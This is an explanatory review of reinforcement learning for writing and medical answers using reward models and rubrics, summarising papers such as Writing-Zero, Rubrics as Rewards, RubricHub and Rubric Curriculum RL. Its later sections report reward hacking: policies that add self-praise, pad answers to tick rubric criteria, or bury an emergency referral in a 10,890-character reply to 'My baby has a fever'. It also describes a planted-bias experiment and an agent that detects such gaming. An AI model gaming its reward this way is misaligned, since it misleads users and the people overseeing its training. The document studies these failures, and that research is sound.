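In *Writing-Zero*, a reasoning grader produced a better policy than a scalar reward model, even though the grader was less accurate. The researchers trained the same base model once with each and scored the results with a third reward model, fitted to preferences on their own test prompts. The policy trained with the reasoning grader scored 3.84, against 2.83 for the one trained with the scalar model. The scalar model's policy wrote answers that were 45% longer on average and contained seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request, and some became unreadable. However, on WritingBench, a public benchmark scored by a language model, this policy received 8.87, the highest score in the study, while the other received 8.29.

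A likely reason is that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs weights all errors equally, although some affect training more than others. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons. A consistent bias toward self-praise pushes every update in the same direction, and the policy soon produces more self-praise than the test pairs contained. However, Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the reward model, so the random reference may explain some of the improvement.

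Reward models that reason before giving a verdict aren't always better than those that answer at once. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they do better on validation data, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains both kinds to judge stories, using preferences inferred from Reddit votes. It also notes that a reward model that agrees with preferences on existing stories won't necessarily be reliable on what a policy writes later. Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy may therefore choose the wrong one. It is better to test the model with a short training run and have human readers judge the result.

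### Combining a quality score with rules

Many writing requests include requirements that are easier to check than quality. Liao and colleagues give the example of an advertising slogan that must begin with X and have at most 15 words. Their writing reward model gave 9.0 to a slogan that broke both rules and 8.9 to one that followed them. They therefore added a second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which lists the requirements in a prompt and checks whether an answer meets all of them.

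Averaging the two signals is the obvious solution, but a well-written answer that breaks a rule can still end up above the group mean, and training then reinforces it. RLMR instead subtracts a penalty, δ, from every answer that breaks a rule, and makes it just large enough to put all such answers below the mean:

δ = (n × r_max + n × γ − sum of all rewards) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of answers, k the number that break a rule, r_max the highest reward among those k, and γ the required distance below the mean. Suppose three answers receive rewards of 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a rule, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, so the rewards become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5. Before the penalty, GRPO would have given the first two answers the same advantage, +0.71. Afterwards the advantages are +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. Training now discourages responses like the rule-breaking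 answer, but less strongly than responses like the third. If every answer breaks a rule, the formula divides by zero, and the method discards the group.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 scored WritingBench, while IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as word counts.

| Training reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
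| Writing reward model only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR without filtering of uninformative groups | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

Training on the writing reward alone raised the reward model's score the most, but answers grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens and the policy got worse at following instructions. The rule check revealed this decline, much as programming tests revealed the damage in DeepSeek's run. Most of RLMR's lead over simple averaging on WritingBench appeared only when the researchers also filtered out groups that provided little training signal, so the penalty formula accounts for less of the improvement in writing than the final row suggests, although it accounts for all of the improvement on IFEval.

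### Whether readers notice the gains

Both Alibaba teams asked people to compare the final models' writing. Writing-R1 is a version of *Writing-Zero* trained from a model that had already learned to reason before it writes. In the table, "better" means that people preferred the model trained with the reasoning grader.

| Comparison | Prompts | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 and its starting model | 166 | 28% | 64% | 8% |
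| Writing-R1 and the same model trained with a scalar reward | 166 | 17% | 72% | 11% |
| Story model of Li and colleagues and its starting model | 300 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| The story model and a version trained with a scalar reward | 300 | 67% | 12% | 21% |
| The story model and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 59% | 16% | 25% |

Training against a preference-based grader can evidently produce gains that people notice. When people saw a difference between Writing-R1 and its starting model, they preferred Writing-R1 in 47 of 60 comparisons, far more than chance would produce. The evidence that it beats the scalar version is much weaker. It won 28 comparisons and lost 18, a split that would often arise by chance between equally good models. The scalar reward's dramatic failure was in the policies trained directly from a base model, and the team didn't report a human comparison of those.

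Li and colleagues found larger effects and also ran a cleaner test. They trained two story models with the same algorithm but different reward models, and people preferred the one trained with the reasoning grader in 62.7% of comparisons. The reasoning grader was also much more accurate than the other reward model, so the result fits the common-sense view that training with a better grader produces a better writing model. The result is limited to one kind of story and the tastes of one group of annotators.

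The human results for RLMR are harder to interpret. On 200 prompts, its answers won 45.5% of comparisons against the model trained on the writing reward alone and 33.5% against the model trained on the average of the two signals. A 33.5% win rate is an advantage only if ties are common. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

None of these comparisons shows whether long reasoning itself improves writing. Writing-R1 and its starting model both reason before they write, so people comparing them were judging the effect of the training. Bhaskar and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning but measured the gains on benchmarks, so we don't know whether readers would notice them. The closest human evidence is the small experiment with student readers, who preferred the reasoning models' stories much less strongly than the automatic judge did.

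## Rubrics as rewards

A preference pair records which answer someone chose but not why, so a reward model has to infer the reasons. With a rubric, someone writes the reasons down first, as weighted criteria. A grader marks each criterion as met or not, and a program adds up the marks to produce a reward.

### From criteria to a score

Most criteria describe something a good answer should contain, and others describe faults. The reward is

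reward = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / total weight

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the company Scale AI that appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) get this form by wording faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". They point out that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion that a rule can check.

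Suppose a tenant asks for a letter of advice about a landlord who won't return a deposit, and a model writes two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a written demand with a deadline | 5 | Met | Met |
| Lists the evidence to collect | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met |
| Fault: promises that the tenant will win | 4 | Avoided | Committed |
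| Reward | | 11/14 = 0.79 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Reward if the rubric omits the fault | | 7/10 = 0.70 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

If these two answers were the whole group, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 and B −1. Deleting the fault from the rubric would swap the signs, so training would reinforce the false promise. A wins only if the fault's weight is more than 3, the weight of the criterion that A misses. At a weight of 2, B would win 10 to 9.

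Some rubrics subtract a fault's weight when an answer commits the fault, instead of adding the weight when an answer avoids it. Answer A would then earn 7/10 and answer B 6/10. For any one prompt, both versions rank the answers identically, and GRPO's standardisation turns their scores into identical advantages.

Rubric authors can't foresee every fault. In one example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked, and in another, a vague criterion lets an incorrect answer pass. A policy can learn to exploit such gaps during training.

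### What Rubrics as Rewards tested

Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt, averaging 7.5 criteria, using a reference answer that stood in for an expert. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric lists that figure as an essential criterion. A rubric like this is close to an answer key, and any error in the reference answer becomes an error in the reward.

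They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and compared five kinds of reward:

- **Direct rating:** the grader rates the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.
- **Reference rating:** the grader rates the answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference answer.
- **Generic rubric:** the grader applies the same equally weighted criteria to every prompt.
- **Explicit rubric:** the grader marks each criterion in the prompt's own rubric, and the formula combines the marks. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and faults 0.9.
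- **Implicit rubric:** the grader reads the prompt's whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

The implicit rubric, in which the grader weighs the criteria without the formula, did best overall. Its relative gain over direct rating was up to 31% on HealthBench, the benchmark with physicians' rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fixed weights are easier to inspect, but Gunjal and colleagues found that they can be brittle. The generic rubric did worse than the prompt-specific ones. The researchers attribute this to requirements and common errors that a general list misses.

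The HealthBench gain may partly reflect how closely the training resembled the test, since GPT-4o-mini graded both using rubrics. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more independent evidence because that benchmark has an answer key, but it tests science questions, not advice.

Another experiment compared rubrics written with and without expert guidance. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

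| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Reference rating | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with direct rating, a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12.0. The rubric format and the expert knowledge in the reference answer therefore help by similar amounts, and their benefits partly overlap. The last two rows differ by only 1.1 points, which suggests that one good answer per prompt gives a model most of what it needs to write useful criteria, though the gap is too small to show that models write better criteria than physicians. An expert may also find it easier to supply or approve an answer than to write a full rubric.

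The details of the rubric mattered less than the letter example might suggest. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the fault criteria left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect models write poor fault criteria because writing good ones requires anticipating the mistakes a policy will make. A fault criterion changes the ranking only if some answers contain that fault.

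### Rubrics written by physicians

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. GPT-4.1 marks the answers. OpenAI found that the model's verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

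How reassuring this is depends on how well physicians agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that disagreement depends far more on the particular case than on the physician or specialty. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information that someone could have obtained, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Adding details about the patient to a prompt might therefore prevent some disagreements. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause, so nobody yet knows how to remove it by writing better criteria.

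HealthBench also shows that average scores can hide poor worst-case performance. Leading models doubled their averages within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance drops by a third in the worst case and that models remain unreliable in emergencies. A weighted sum used as a training reward has the same weakness, because meeting many minor criteria can offset one dangerous mistake.

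### Rubrics written by models at scale

Physicians' time is expensive, so developers often have models write the criteria. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, produced about 110,000 rubrics this way at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Writing and medical prompts have more than 30 criteria each on average. The process has three stages:

1. A model drafts criteria while looking at a sample response, which keeps them specific, and follows general principles such as testing one thing per criterion.
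2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce drafts, and a model merges them to reduce the influence of any one model's preferences.
3. A model compares two strong responses and adds criteria that separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one. Without this stage, strong answers would often tie.

Training Qwen3-14B-Base with rubrics from a single model and a simple prompt gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Adding the three stages one by one raised this to 63.8, 65.0 and 66.2. The team also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions. Training on the same questions with the new rubrics raised the score from 47.7 to 62.1. Evidently, model-written rubrics can vary widely in quality.

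The benefit also depends on the task. The chat version in the table is Alibaba's own, without extended reasoning. The full recipe first fine-tunes the base model on high-scoring answers and then applies reinforcement learning.

| Qwen3-14B | HealthBench | WritingBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8 | 44.9 | 36.0 |
| Alibaba's chat version | 46.7 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with rubrics only | 66.2 | 76.3 | 62.9 |
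| Full recipe | 69.3 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

The full recipe beats the chat version by 22.6 points on HealthBench but by only 5.8 on creative writing, where reinforcement learning alone scores slightly below the chat version. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers used for fine-tuning, so some of the creative writing lead comes from imitating a stronger model. The gain is probably larger on HealthBench because much of a good medical answer consists of facts, questions and warnings that someone can list. A list of what a story should contain is a much weaker guide to its quality.

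When a task has clear criteria, model graders can apply them fairly reliably. In a comparison of human and model verdicts on 940 criteria, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter grader and between 0.74 and 0.80 for graders with 30 billion parameters or more.

Including faults again caused problems, lowering the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. The team attributes the drop to graders' poor accuracy in marking faults. Leaving out a fault can reward a bad answer, as in the tenant's letter, but a fault that the grader often misjudges adds noise to every group. A developer could keep only the few most important faults and check by hand that the grader recognises them.

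Human-written rubrics show a clearer advantage in other tests than in Gunjal and colleagues' training experiment. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, some with misleading surface appeal, and had experts write a rubric for each prompt. Graders judged the pairs considerably better with the experts' rubrics than with model-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that physicians' criteria written for a specific prompt were better at telling good answers from bad than their more general criteria.

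These results are compatible. The models that wrote Gunjal and colleagues' best rubrics had a reference answer, and the policy being trained was a small model whose answers probably differed in obvious ways. The pairs of answers in *RubricBench* are harder to tell apart, more like those of a strong policy late in training. Human criteria may therefore matter most for models that are already good.

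### Rubrics mined from writing requests

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) tried to write better criteria for judging prose without relying on experts. For each writing request, Qwen3-32B first proposes 15 to 20 qualities the text might need, at least half of them specific to the request. It then merges these into 5 to 8, because overlapping criteria would count the same quality twice. Finally, it describes several levels of performance for each quality, so an answer can earn partial credit. For an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant and supports the conclusion, and whether the text explains the connection. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the maximum possible.

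The writing model is also given the rubric before it writes. A second small model, trained on the mined rubrics, writes a rubric for each new request, so users only have to supply the request. The team used about 15,000 prompts for fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. On WritingBench, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.681 to 0.863. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the rubrics and example answers and graded outputs during training, scored 0.788.

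Mined rubrics beat rubrics written in a single step by 0.097, both after fine-tuning alone and after reinforcement learning. Since reinforcement learning didn't widen the lead, the advantage probably came from better examples and the guidance the writer receives. That guidance complicates the comparison with Qwen3-32B, because a model given a detailed brief has an easier task than one that must work out what the reader wants. WritingBench also scores answers against criteria written for each request, so a model trained to satisfy such criteria should do well on it whether or not readers prefer its prose.

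### Rubric Curriculum RL

All of these methods rely on a stronger model or on experts for the criteria, the example answers or the grading. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper from the University of Oxford and Microsoft Research, claims that a model can improve without new data, human annotation or a stronger teacher. Its premise is that judging a text is easier than producing one, so a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes.

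To test this, they had a model write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair, and select the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then judged the selected story against others by the same model. The selected stories won more than half the time even when the model chose from only two, and they won more often when the model was larger or had more stories to choose from.

This test is easy to pass. Suppose the quality of two stories differs by D and the model picks the better one with probability p. The expected quality of its choice exceeds the average of the two by (2p − 1)D/2, which is positive if p is above 0.5. A model that is right 55% of the time gains 0.05D, while a perfect judge gains 0.5D. Passing the test shows that the model's choices carry some information about quality, as measured by GPT-5.2, but not that the model is a good judge. Some information may still be enough for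 training, because small advantages add up over many updates.

Training works as follows:

1. A copy of the original model, which stays fixed, acts as the grader.
2. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt. For one criterion, the grader compares each pair, and an answer's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.
3. Every 100 steps, a new criterion joins the rubric. The newest one receives half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. When the fifth arrives, it counts for 1/2 and each of the other four for 1/8.

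The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept improving but the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100. The method requires many comparisons for each prompt. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to those of the same model before training 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had independently picked the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38%, so the preference reflects differences that all of them noticed.

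The table separates the two parts of the method on FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares each trained model's stories with those of the starting model.

| Grading | All criteria at once | New criterion every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer scored separately | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Answers compared in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparing answers accounts for most of the gain. Adding criteria gradually contributed 4.3 points when combined with comparisons and nothing without them. Three runs with the criteria in random orders scored between 73.9% and 81.0%, so the effect of adding them gradually is hard to measure precisely. Adding criteria gradually mattered more on HealthBench. Scoring answers separately with gradually added criteria improved the score by 13.4%, almost as much as the full method's 14.6%, while using all the criteria at once improved it by 8.3%. Motwani and colleagues explain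 that health criteria are easier to check, so a grader can score an answer reliably without comparing it to another.

The claim to need no human annotation is true only in the sense that nobody labelled the policy's answers. People specified the story rubric by hand, and the 13 health criteria came from HealthBench's own evaluation rubrics, which physicians wrote. The health result therefore shows that a model can make good use of expert criteria without a separate rubric for every prompt, but not that it can work out for itself what good medical advice requires. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts this harder task by having the model being trained research and write its own criteria.

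### Where judging is easier than writing

The premise holds best when drafts differ in ways a reader can point to, such as a missing requirement or a plot that doesn't make sense. It also holds better when the model writing the drafts is weak. Motwani and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model won 12.1% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family before training and 40.0% after. Training on its own judgements brought it closer to a level that larger models had already reached. The strongest models may not improve in the same way, because their drafts are closer in quality and harder to rank. It is encouraging, though, that the trained model's win rate over its starting model rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

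High agreement between people and model graders can overstate how well the graders judge prose. In *R2-Write*, three experts agreed with about 90% of model graders' rubric scores for creative writing and reports. But the experts saw the graders' scores and reasoning first, and it is easier to accept a plausible judgement than to reach the same one independently. Motwani and colleagues note that when experts rate creative writing independently, they agree only moderately with each other, with a kappa of about 0.6.

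A rubric can also favour the qualities that are easiest to judge. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined ratings of six student essays and 24 model-written essays in Korean, which three readers had scored on 16 criteria. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher out of 100, and spelling conventions and appropriate register accounted for 45% of the gap. The students scored highest, or tied for highest, on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, where the readers agreed only weakly. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few essays, but a policy trained on the total score would get its most consistent reward for correctness and a much noisier one for originality.

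Models can prefer the wrong text even when an expert's version is available. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had a model score expert-written scientific prose and a model's imitation of it. With the initial rubrics, the experts' writing averaged 3.4 and the imitation 7.6 on held-out papers. The criteria rewarded the imitation for restating material from the whole paper and penalised the experts for details they had deliberately left out. Another model then repeatedly revised the grading instructions, using examples where the grader had preferred the imitation, and the experts' writing scored higher from the fourth revision onward. The grader learned to recognise good scientific writing only because the researchers had experts' work to correct it with.

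## How models learn to game rubric rewards, and the repairs tried

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without writing better answers. It can write text that the grader credits for criteria the text doesn't meet, or it can meet the criteria but get worse in ways they don't cover. A better grader helps only with the first problem, so developers need to know how much each contributes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

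### When the grader is wrong

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large model-written collection from Li Auto. Within each field, the runs differed only in the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs considerably more to run.

A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

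Every 25 updates, the researchers listed the criteria that the training grader had started to credit since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts does not count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

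| Exploitation rate | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no safer. In medicine, their rate under the weak grader again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The starting level is weak evidence of gaming by itself, because a grader that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some criteria at every check. The rise is stronger evidence, although random mistakes also make up a larger share of new credits once real gains run out. HealthBench scores provide some outside confirmation. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 updates, then slipped to 27.7% by update 450, losing about a fifth of its gain but still scoring higher than the model it started from. The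 policy trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%.

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had language models describe and sort them. Most fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below apply the categories to the tenant's letter.

| Grader's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a written demand with a deadline. The letter recommends a written demand but sets no deadline. |
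| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a list of evidence. The letter says "prepare a strong case", and the grader assumes that this includes evidence. |
| Credit for the right topic | 29.4% | The criterion asks when the landlord must return the deposit. The letter discusses deposit law in general. |

The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Clearer criteria might prevent some of these mistakes, but under RubricHub's drafting rules each criterion should already contain only one requirement, so that rule alone is evidently not enough.

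A criterion counts as wrongly credited here when three panel models reject it, and those models may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 82, the strong grader about 80, and the weak grader 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong grader therefore matched experts about as well as the panel members did, and some of the 15–21% counted as its errors may be disagreement between equally good judges. The evidence against the weak grader is stronger. But the experts had marked ordinary answers from GPT-4, not answers from a policy trained to please a grader, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per configuration.

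### When the answer meets the rubric and gets worse

For the other half of the study, the panel compared the final medical policy from the strong-grader run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The published counts without ties give slightly higher figures, 86.3% and 82.2%.)

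On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model higher only on completeness, which rose from 4.56 to 5.63. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues traced this to what the rubrics reward. Of the weight across the 12,956 criteria they sorted, 90.2% rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% rewards it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing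 every way an answer can mislead or ramble.

However, the judges without the rubric were instructed to score conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and rank a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. Judges with other instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where inclusion accounts for less of the weight (76.1%). Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where it had a preference. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody retrained the policy with a more balanced rubric.

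Fault criteria lowered Li and colleagues' score on HealthBench. This may also be partly because HealthBench mostly rewards answers for what they include, so it would miss much of the benefit of penalising errors.

A stronger grader reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Overall quality still fell by 0.95 points in medicine, compared with 2.26 under the weaker grader, and by 0.31 points in science, compared with 1.65. Even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model before this training.

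### When minor criteria outweigh the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in clinical consultation but explained it differently. When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points with advice nobody asked for. By this explanation, the problem is how the reward combines the criteria, even if each criterion is sensible.

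The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the usual score, based on each conversation's own rubric. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

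One test prompt reads only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Under one of them, the answer must not distract the user from seeking care by burying the referral in text.

An experiment on the reward itself shows why a policy would learn this. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without saying anything about it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. Both of these serious faults changed the reward less than a harmless paraphrase did, which changed it by 1.1 points.

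They then changed one part of the reward at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
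| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length alone is not the cause. Penalizing drift from the starting model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but only when the penalty was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

The paper's own repair, a protocol-level rubric, sorts a long checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. For a prompt from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds that credit if the answer contains a serious fault, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent.

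Grouping criteria gives the policy little reward for meeting one unless it is also likely to meet the others. Suppose a group contains three criteria with a weight of 10 each, and meeting one doesn't affect the chance of meeting another. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion always adds 10 points. In the group, it adds an average of 30 times the probability that the answer meets the other two. If the policy meets each of those 10% of the time, meeting the third adds only 0.3 points, compared with 24.3 if it meets each 90% of the time.

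The table supports both explanations. Adding one missing criterion to the sum recovered 8.2 points of appropriateness, and regrouping the existing criteria recovered 8.9. The protocol-level rubric with the added criterion recovered 17.1. However, the added criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria test, so part of its gain comes from training the model on what the evaluation measures.

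In a simpler repair, the grader read the whole checklist and gave one overall score. This did about as well as the protocol-level rubric, with appropriateness reaching 36.7. This implicit rubric also did best for Gunjal and colleagues. But in science, where many criteria require a derivation and not just a mention, it recovered little, and the protocol-level rubric did clearly better.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material for one group can compensate for failing another, and answers from models trained on protocol-level rubrics were still three times as long as the untrained model's. Fine-tuning on RubricHub's published example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, worked much better. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as the protocol-level rubric.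 Rubrics can evidently be safe for choosing among a few answers but fail as rewards over hundreds of training updates. Fine-tuning also lowered scores by about five points on each of two multiple-choice tests in medicine and science.

The direction of the main result is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures, and it agreed with physicians almost as much as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65). When another judge from the same family as the training grader did the scoring, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. The experiments also took their rubrics from the same source as Mahmoud and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

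### Planting a bias to see when gaming starts

A real grader has many overlapping biases, which makes it hard to tell when gaming began or what caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding a known bias. One grader scored each answer against the rubric. Another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a certain format. The researchers trained the policy on the total but recorded the two parts separately.

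Tests of each bias on instruction following and on HealthBench prompts produced clear reward hacking in six of eight runs. The hacking began between update 68 (blessings in medical answers) and update 478 (self-praise in instruction following).

How soon the policy learned to exploit a feature depended on how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if good answers contain the feature more often than poor ones do. Blessings in medical answers had a ratio of 1.02, so learning to answer well did not make them less common. Self-praise in instruction following had a ratio of 0.53, and the policy took much longer to start exploiting it, so a short test run could miss a serious bias.

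Training on HealthBench prompts without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Some of the affected models' scores hardly declined on Arena-Hard, possibly because that benchmark's judge also rewarded their new behaviors.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect gaming from training logs. It has access to prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it began. Across the six runs, the best version's estimate of when the shortcut began was off by 20 updates on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the gaming in three of the six runs, because a habit such as self-praise looks unremarkable unless it is compared with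 earlier answers. The test was fairly easy, though, because each run had only one planted bias. The agent also doesn't repair the reward.

### Stopping in time

If gaming grows with training, a developer can stop training before the gaming does much harm. It is hard to know when, though, because the training grader's score keeps rising. The developer could use a reference panel to decide, but that means running three expensive models at every check.

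Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that is easier to compute, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The gap is the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers without the rubric, minus the average with it. If these averages are −0.9 and −0.6, for example, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same way whether or not it sees the rubric.

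Under the weak grader, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, then stalled or widened. In all four runs, that point was within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. Across three model sizes in medicine, stopping there lost at most 0.13% of the panel-measured reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the checkpoint that the training grader scored highest.

This method can't detect what the rubric leaves out. Under the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the final medical policy.

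In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model's answers an average score of 0.75 when the model could see the medical rubric. When the rubric was hidden, training with the weak grader never raised the score above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria, so much of what it lacked was knowledge of what an answer to a given prompt should contain.

### Hiding some of the criteria

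Another way to slow gaming is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every update. It scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable.

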